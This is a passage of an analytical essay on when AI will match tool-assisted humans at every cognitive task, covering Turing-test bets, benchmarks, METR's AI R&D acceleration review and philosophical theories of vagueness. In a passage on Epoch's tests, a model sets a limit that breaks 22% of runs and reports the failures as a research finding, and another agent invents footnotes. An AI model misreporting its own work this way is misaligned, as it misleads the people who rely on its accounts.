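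Two hours give a judge time to teach the candidate something new and see whether it learns, or to return to an earlier answer. But with only three judges, the computer could pass by luck. If each judge had an 80% chance of unmasking it, it would still fool at least two of them about one time in ten. The ranking would rule out some of these lucky passes, but Kurzweil can call for extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money for them, and each would give the computer another chance to pass.

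The bet also uses the wrong human standard for dating when AI will match tool-assisted people. Its rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether by a neural implant or by "the use of an external computer". This definition excludes tool-assisted people, and it applies to the judges as well as the candidates. A win for Kurzweil would show that a machine can pass for an unaided person in conversation with unaided judges.

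In April 2026, the entry for Kapor and Kurzweil's 2002 wager, *Bet 1*, still listed no winner, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029. He has been careful about claiming victory. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he published a transcript to show how poor its conversation was. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

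Forecasters on the site Metaculus favour Kurzweil to win the bet. By October 2025, 525 of them had answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), and they put his chances at 85%. That month, the median forecast for a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was 10 May 2029. If both forecasts are right, the bet may be settled only months before it expires.

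### Three meanings of "any"

A conversation, however long, covers only some of what people do with their minds. "Any cognitive task" could mean most tasks, every task that most people can do, or every task that anyone can do.

Under a "most tasks" standard, a machine qualifies once it can do more than half the tasks on some list. The result depends on how the list is divided. If legal research is one entry and bookkeeping is forty, a machine that is good at bookkeeping is much closer to qualifying than one that is good at legal research.

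"Every task that most people can do" is a harder standard to meet than it sounds. It leaves out proving theorems and designing microchips, but it includes many tasks that people find too easy to mention, such as learning a card game from a friend's muddled explanation or moving an article from one website to another without losing the footnotes. A machine could be better than professors at mathematics and still fail this standard for years.

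The widest meaning, "every task that anyone can do", compares the machine with the best specialist in each field, who also has the best tools under the augmented-human standard. A machine that satisfies the widest meaning also satisfies the other two. The surveyed AI researchers were responding to a similar difference in wording when they gave median dates 69 years apart for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job.

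Nobody could verify the widest claim by testing tasks one at a time. If a machine were exactly as good as its human rivals at 1,000 tasks, testing it on all of them would take 785,000 comparisons, at 785 per task. Because each test has only an 80% chance of recognising an equal machine, it would fail about 200 of them. Examiners who required a perfect record would wrongly reject it, but if they allowed 200 failures, they might overlook a few tasks at which a machine really was worse.

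### Waiting for the last task

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice between "most" and "every" can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 types of cognitive task, and the years in which machines alone first match augmented humans at each type are normally distributed around 2028, with a standard deviation of four years. These dates are illustrative, not a forecast.

Half of the tasks are then done by 2028, 90% by 2033 and 99% by 2037. The last is done in about 2041. If the dates are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are done by year *t* is

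P(all done by *t*) = Φ((*t* − 2028)/4)¹⁰⁰⁰,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The power of 1,000 keeps this probability close to zero until nearly every task is individually almost certain to be done. Two people who agree on the entire model can therefore give dates 13 years apart, if one means half the tasks and the other means all of them.

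The date when AI matches humans on the last task depends far more on the spread of dates across tasks than on the length of the list. With 10,000 task types instead of 1,000, that date is about 2043, only two years or so later. With 1,000 task types and a standard deviation of eight years, it is about 2054. A forecast of literal arrival therefore depends more on how far behind the hardest tasks are than on whether the list omits some ordinary ones.

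A general advance could bring full arrival forward, but how far depends on whether it completes every outstanding task. Suppose that in 2032, when machines can do 84% of tasks, somebody finds a way for them to keep learning on the job as people do. If this completes all the outstanding tasks at once, arrival has a clear date. If it completes 90% of them and leaves the rest on their old schedule, about 16 tasks remain and the last takes until about 2038, which is only three years earlier than without the advance.

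A few hard tasks have the opposite effect. In the last column of the table below, ten of the 1,000 tasks have dates centred on 2045, with a standard deviation of eight years.

| Share of tasks done | Original model | Advance in 2032 completes 90% of the rest | Ten stubborn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2033 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 99% | 2037 | 2033 | 2039 |
| All | 2041 | 2038 | 2057 |

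The original model and the one with ten stubborn tasks look almost the same until about 2033, but AI matches tool-assisted humans at every task 16 years later in the second than in the first. Even an excellent record of progress on most tasks is therefore weak evidence of when AI will match humans at the last one.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI comes to match humans at real tasks one by one or many at once. It collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 work tasks. It found few "crashing waves", which are abrupt jumps in ability on narrow sets of tasks. Most of the progress was broad and continuous. This suggests that the dates when AI matches humans at different tasks are not independent, because the same improvements help with many tasks at once. However, the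 study covered only text-based tasks that language models could plausibly address, so it probably leaves out many of the tasks that will take AI longest to match.

### Set tasks and whole jobs

Tests of professional work give very different impressions of how many tasks AI still can't do as well as humans. On OpenAI's GDPval, models attempt tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a sales presentation or an accounting spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare each result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work at least as good.

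Scores have risen fast. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

Because ties count in the machine's favour, equal performance can score above 50%. Two equally good workers who tied in a fifth of comparisons would each score 60%. GPT-5.4's score of 83% still suggests that it was ahead on average, because it lost only 17% of comparisons and would have won fewer than it lost only if more than about two thirds had been ties. It could still have been worse at particular tasks.

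The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives a much lower figure. It consists of 240 real projects that freelancers completed, including animations, architectural plans, data analysis and web applications. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work and $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

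When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for its Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. The best success rate rose sixfold within a year, but Fable 5 still failed on more than four in five projects.

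The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as the human working time for a project rose. This is evidence against the explanation that agents fail at whole projects because small errors accumulate, since they would then fail more often on longer projects. An agent that got each step of a ten-step project right 83% of the time would complete the whole project only about 16% of the time. These figures match the two benchmark scores, but only by coincidence, since the scores come from different models and different work.

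A better explanation is *jaggedness*, meaning that an AI system may be far above human level at one task and below it at another that looks similar. On the index, agents finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they cannot reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks that a skilled professional does quickly. A project that combines several kinds of work fails if the agent is bad at any one of them. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it should have been rendered from was crude and misshapen.

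The jaggedness of AI abilities also affects how well AI systems grade work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated evaluator and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. To catch the false bathroom picture, an evaluator has to inspect the model in the design software, and AI systems are bad at using such software. Automated grading could therefore make AI that matches humans at every cognitive task seem closer than it is.

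The two benchmarks also differ in how much the examiners do beforehand. A GDPval task comes with everything needed to complete it, whereas in ordinary work, finding out what the client wants and which files matter is a large part of the job. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized GDPval for providing everything up front, and that GDPval's human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, and concluded that the tasks in all three were too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation of a profession.

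*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a harder benchmark from SemiAnalysis, with long assignments in eleven fields. In one finance assignment, the model has to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12% in early November, and nearly all scored zero in finance and law. The designers wanted tasks that current models would usually fail, so 12% is not an estimate of how much expert work AI can do. Some models also lost points because their safety filters stopped them from attempting certain tasks in biology and computer security. A definition of when AI matches humans also has to settle whether a model can "do" a task it refuses.

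In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, gave AI agents three of his ordinary tasks in February, and they failed all of them. One agent built a working website for an economic model but got the model's predictions wrong. Another wrote an article with so many small faults that he would rather have started again. The agents did worst on the task he found easiest, copying a finished article onto two websites. One could not copy and paste the text, and another invented the footnotes.

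By October the systems had improved. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. An employee who met 65% would still have to redo the task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) tested six models the next month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

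Epoch's results also show how a test can understate progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that machines can already do, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay low even as machines do more of the job.

When a machine masters one part of a job, people spend more time on the other parts, and some of these prove difficult for machines in ways nobody had thought to test. Epoch AI gives its own podcast as an example. If AI could prepare better questions than the staff can, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. A forecaster who lists a job's tasks today and estimates when AI will master the last of them will probably give too early a date for the whole job, because the list grows.

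None of these tests measures the human contribution, because they compare machines with finished work or with a fixed standard.

### Whether cognitive work can be separated from the rest

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical labour and any project that requires direct contact with the client, for practical reasons. A tutoring session or a building inspection would have been hard to stage for every model. Forecasters who consider only cognitive tasks draw a similar line, and people disagree about whether it reflects a real division in human work.

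Separating cognitive tasks from physical ones is useful because machines may well master thinking long before they master movement, and a single date for both would hide the earlier event. Turing's test used typed messages so that a machine's lack of a human body would not count against it. One can generalise his rule by counting as cognitive any task a person could do through a screen and a keyboard. This would include a surgeon's choice of operation but not the operation itself.

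Kapor's reason for betting against the machine challenges this separation. He argued that people are embodied, and that much of what they know and talk about comes from perceiving the world and moving around in it. If he is right, a machine without a body may fail even at some purely verbal tasks. Language models have weakened his argument, since they learned from text to discuss heat and hunger well enough to pass for human in a short chat. But it still applies to jobs that alternate between thinking and handling objects. For example, a mechanic may diagnose a fault by listening to an engine, loosening a part and listening again. Her diagnosis depends on what she chooses to touch next, even if someone could divide her work into "cognitive" and "physical" steps.

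Under Turing's rule, most social tasks count as cognitive, because people can teach, negotiate and console through a screen. Some of these tasks depend on who is doing them as well as on what they say. A patient might want bad news from a person, and a company might accept a settlement only from someone it could later hold responsible. If an evaluator counts such preferences, the machine fails however good its words are. Hiding the machine's identity would remove the preference, but the test would then no longer describe a task that anyone would knowingly give to a machine.

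The definition of "cognitive" matters most for the last few tasks AI would match, which often have a physical or social part. In the 1,000-task model, excluding the ten latest tasks as not purely cognitive would move the date when AI matches humans at every task from about 2041 to 2037, without any change in AI capabilities.

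## Why steady progress may show no threshold

Even if everyone agreed on the judges, the tools and the list of tasks, people wouldn't notice AI matching tool-assisted humans when it happened unless something visibly changed. If AI improves in small steps, the first model to match them will look much like the one before it.

### Continuous progress can be fast

Progress is *continuous* if no single step takes a technology far ahead of its existing trend. One way to measure a step is by how early it arrives. If batteries have been improving by 10 units a year and a new one scores 5 units above the trend, it has arrived six months early.

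Continuous progress can be fast. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster. If the improvements had been equal, each would have cut the previous training time by about 4%, and no single one would have marked a threshold between slow and fast training.

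AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, examined 37 trends in the history of technology for exceptions, meaning single events that brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and found ten. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a message from more than a week to hours. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the world's longest bridge span, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive. The researchers chose some of the trends because they suspected a jump, so such events are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

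### The record since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Its units are arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models. The table shows some of the models that held the highest score.

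| Model | Release | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI finds that the record has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The step from o1-mini to o1 is the steepest in the table, yet it put o1 only about two months ahead of the later trend.

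AI could go from far below augmented humans to far above them without a jump that AI Impacts would count as a discontinuity. At 14 points a year, even a jump worth ten years of progress would be 140 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

The pace has changed, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. On the index, Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose from roughly 8 to 15 points a year.

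An acceleration like this steepens the trend without causing a sudden jump, so it is hard to see at first. A month after the pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the best model scores only about half a point higher than it otherwise would have, while Epoch's 90% interval for the score of a single model such as o1 is nearly three points wide.

METR's *time horizons* show a similar pattern in more familiar units. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined tasks that take people about a second with research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, gave the same tasks to the models, and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time.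 The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 41 minutes for o1, nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Two people looking at the same smooth trend can therefore disagree by a factor of about eleven on how long a task the model "can do".

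METR's method also has an upper limit. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, and the newest models succeed at most of the tasks it has. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it regards any higher figure from its current tasks as unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests, and said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026).

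The evidence for continuity is weakest for the most capable models. If time horizons had jumped from 20 hours to 200, METR's tasks could not have shown it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that something like this happened with Mythos Preview. It converts the model's index score into a time horizon of 87 hours, about seven times that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. If that is right, Mythos Preview came about six months ahead of the trend. But the 87-hour estimate extends the relation between index scores and time horizons beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

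Progress appears much slower in records of real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks to estimate that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons calculated from index scores are 33 and 41 times as long. The difference is partly because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Both the benchmarks and the workplace records show gradual improvement, but the benchmarks indicate that it has gone much further.

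### Smooth gains that look like jumps

Gradual improvement can produce a sudden change in what a machine can finish. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a machine gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. At 90% reliability per step, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. Someone who saw only finished tasks would think the machine had improved suddenly.

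The length of the task determines when the change comes. In the table below, the machine's error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 77% | 8% | about 0% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% | about 0% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 98% | 86% | 21% |

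People who do 50-step tasks see the biggest change between years two and four, while those who do 500-step tasks still find the machine useless. Each group might name a year when AI "arrived" in its work, but the years differ, and the average over all tasks rises smoothly. The example leaves out a machine's ability to notice and fix its mistakes, which would make the change come sooner for long tasks.

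Researchers disputed this effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they were large enough, then suddenly did well. GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit arithmetic until it reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models.

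Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. If only a completely correct sum earns credit, an answer with one wrong digit scores zero, so the score behaves like the 50-step task. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

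Their argument explains many of the jumps, but those jumps can still matter. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so all-or-nothing scoring is right for her. Some jumps also appear under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Such cases seem uncommon in ordinary work, since Mertens and colleagues found few abrupt jumps in their study of more than 6,000 work tasks.

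### From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months

Rapid progress on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark casts doubt on the idea that AI could match tool-assisted humans without anyone noticing. The benchmark is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. At its usual rate, the Epoch index would have risen by only about six points over the same months.

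The test was designed to measure how well a machine learns something unfamiliar, which many researchers regard as the main ability that AI still lacks. If most of the remaining tasks depend on that ability, AI could master them together within a few months. Employers would notice without an index if an AI that could not learn a new procedure in March could learn it as well as any employee by September.

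The underlying ability may not have changed as abruptly as the score. A test on which every model scores close to zero can't show whether models are getting nearer to success. The software around a model also affects its score. On the day that Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation also ran it with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context, and it scored 99.9%. Both results came from the same model, so the 37-point difference can't reflect progress over time. Still, users benefit from the software as well as the model, and a large improvement in either could make people suddenly notice what AI can do.

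### AI that speeds up AI research

A stronger reason to expect a visible change is that AI may speed up its own development. The closest outside examination of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

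This conclusion rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

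METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of that acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

Anthropic's employees describe a far larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR rightly treats these answers as very weak evidence, since METR (2026) had noted in May that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

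Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that the company advances 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

### A numerical threshold that nobody could date

Before METR published its report, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Anthropic had chosen that doubling as a warning line, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors.) Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development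 by the time it reaches that point.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

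METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the November report that Anthropic had crossed it.

METR and Anthropic may disagree less than the headlines suggest. METR's doubling covers progress from every cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is still below Anthropic's threshold. These figures are uncertain, and a modest increase in the share credited to AI would put Anthropic above that threshold.

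Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

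Other explanations of the speed-up give AI less credit. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that has continued since, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI coding agents were not good enough then to have caused that. Each company has had one doubling, at different times, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

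In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the same scores quite well. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope, but not this combination.

Even with confidential data and weeks to study them, reviewers could not agree whether Anthropic had crossed its numerical threshold by July, by October or not at all. The threshold for matching tool-assisted humans at every cognitive task is much less exact and covers far more kinds of work.

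### When acceleration would be obvious

A doubling of pace is small compared with what a feedback loop could produce. Let *x* be the progress made from now on, measured in years at today's pace, and suppose that each year's worth of progress doubles the speed of research. Then

d*x*/d*t* = 2ˣ.

In this model, the first year's worth of progress takes a little under nine months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the fifth takes about 16 days. Progress becomes infinitely fast after about 17 months, which is impossible, so something would have to slow it down first. Progress is mathematically continuous until then, but people would see more change in the last few weeks than in the previous several years.

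Whether anything like this happens depends mainly on what limits the pace of research. If experiments need so much computing time that research can never go more than three times as fast as today, the curve becomes a steeper straight line, and the bend may again be hard to see. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in its finding. In METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents had so far made only small contributions, which suggests that they still need people for at least some kinds of research.

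### Which changes people would notice

A jump is easiest to notice when it comes in a single visible object, such as a bridge or a bomb. An AI system that went from failing at most professional work to succeeding at nearly all of it in one release would be similarly easy to notice. The recorded steps in AI progress so far have been at most months ahead of the trend.

Gradual improvement can go unnoticed even when it is fast, partly because most people give AI undemanding tasks. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reported that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions older models already answered well enough. The large gains that year were in software agents, which most people never use. People also get used to what AI can do. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) observed that abilities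 that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates.

Economic figures are less direct evidence. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, though some of that growth came from taking customers from OpenAI. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that employment statistics in Britain and the United States still showed little effect from AI.

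Speed matters most because it determines how long people can disagree about whether AI has arrived. Suppose the most generous definition of arrival and the strictest one are 30 points apart on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, AI takes about two years to get from one to the other, and no month in between stands out. At twice the pace, it takes about one year. In the feedback model, once AI had made three years' worth of progress, it would cover the same 30 points in about seven weeks, fast enough for anyone paying attention to notice. Even then, a few tasks that the index does not measure could remain out of reach.

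## Whether the boundary has an exact location

Gradual progress can cross a boundary at an exact moment if the boundary is precisely defined. Water in a kettle warms gradually, for example, but passes 50°C at a particular moment. "As good as a tool-assisted human at any cognitive task" is a vague boundary, and philosophers have long argued about what happens when something crosses one in small steps.

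Doubt about whether such AI has arrived can come from too little evidence as well as from vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* separates borderline cases that a better method could settle from those that no method could. A mother who can't tell by looking at her son whether he is obese can calculate his body mass index, but no amount of counting will reveal the smallest number of grains that makes a heap. Similarly, if examiners have compared a machine with lawyers on only 50 contracts, another thousand comparisons may settle whether it drafts them as well. But if the machine matches people at 995 tasks out of 1,000, and the examiners take "any" to allow a few exceptions without having agreed how many, more testing won't settle whether it has crossed the boundary.

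### The argument that AI can never arrive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the first version of the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. "Sorites" comes from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either.

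For the AI version, suppose that developers start from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and make 10,000 small upgrades:

1. GPT-2 had not arrived.
2. If a system has not arrived, one small upgrade does not make it arrive.
3. Therefore no later system arrives, however many upgrades it has had.

In symbols, if A(*n*) means that version *n* has arrived, the premises are ¬A(0) and, for every *n*, ¬A(*n*) → ¬A(*n* + 1). Applying the second premise 10,000 times gives ¬A(10,000).

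Nobody disputes the first premise, since GPT-2 often failed to stay coherent within a paragraph. The small-upgrade premise is also plausible. An upgrade whose only effect is one fewer misplaced comma in a thousand contracts hardly seems enough to take a machine from falling short of people to matching them.

But the conclusion can't be right, because the argument applies however capable version 10,000 is. Even if that version matched the best specialists at every task anyone has thought of, and no person with any tool could improve its work, the argument would imply that it still fell short of tool-assisted humans. The argument also works backwards. If version 10,000 does match them, and removing one small upgrade never makes a difference, then GPT-2 matched them too. The same reasoning would show that no child ever grows up, so it doesn't support doubts that AI will ever match people.

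The natural response is to reject the small-upgrade premise, but in ordinary logic that means accepting that some single upgrade, perhaps the one about the comma, turned a machine that had not arrived into one that had. Most theories of vagueness try either to avoid this consequence or to make it easier to accept. A few philosophers have taken more radical positions. Frege and Russell held that logic doesn't apply to vague words, and Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler concluded that there are no heaps and no bald people. On Unger and Wheeler's view, no machine could ever arrive, but the same reasoning applies to heaps, so this conclusion would not be specific to AI.

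The puzzle arises only if every step is small. If a single release took AI from clearly falling short of tool-assisted humans to clearly matching them at every cognitive task, its release date would be the date of arrival.

To compare the theories, suppose, using invented years, that versions up to number 6,000, released in 2030, have clearly not reached the boundary, and that versions from number 7,000, released in 2036, clearly have. The versions in between are unclear.

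### An exact date that nobody can know

The logician Timothy Williamson defends *epistemicism*, the view that vague words have exact boundaries which we cannot find. Williamson (2016) writes that at some stage removing one grain leaves no heap, but that people have no way of recognising that stage. On this view, some version of the AI, say number 6,412, was the first to count as having arrived, and the small-upgrade premise is false only for the upgrade that produced it. A statement such as "AI had arrived by June 2033" is either true or false, although perhaps nobody can find out which.

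Williamson explains this ignorance by a margin for error. Suppose version 6,412 is the first that has arrived, and a judge says that it has. She is right, but only by luck, because she can't reliably tell it from version 6,411 and would have wrongly said the same about that one. Being right by luck isn't knowledge, so she can know that a version has arrived only if the slightly worse versions have arrived too, which is true only some way past the boundary.

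On this view, a forecast that gives each year a probability makes sense, because there is a real date to be uncertain about. But if two forecasters named different months in 2033, nobody could ever tell which was closer.

The usual objection is that nothing could have put the boundary at version 6,412. Words mean what they do because of how people use them, and nobody uses "arrived" so precisely. In unclear cases, speakers are as hesitant to say that the machine hasn't arrived as to say that it has. Williamson replies that usage does fix the boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, and that no rival theorist can calculate meanings from usage either. He adds that a statement is false whenever nothing makes it true, so if usage is evenly balanced, the machine has not arrived. Philosophers still dispute this last step, and even supporters of epistemicism admit that the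 theory is counterintuitive.

AGI is an especially awkward case for epistemicists because people have changed how they use the term so often. If usage fixes the boundary, the boundary moves when usage changes. "AGI arrived in 2033" could then be true by 2033 usage but false by 2043 usage.

### What holds on every acceptable definition

Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, developed a theory on which there is no hidden date of arrival. Supervaluationists, as its proponents are called, consider all the acceptable ways of making a vague term exact. One definition might count a machine as having arrived when it matches typical professionals at 99% of tasks, and another when it matches the best specialists at 99.9%. A definition on which GPT-2 had arrived is not acceptable, because it contradicts a clear case. A statement is true if it holds on every acceptable definition, false if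 it fails on every one, and otherwise neither.

In the invented example, these definitions give dates from 2031 to 2036. "AI had arrived by 2030" is false, "AI had arrived by 2036" is true, and "AI had arrived by 2033" is neither. The best answer to when AI arrived is therefore a range of years.

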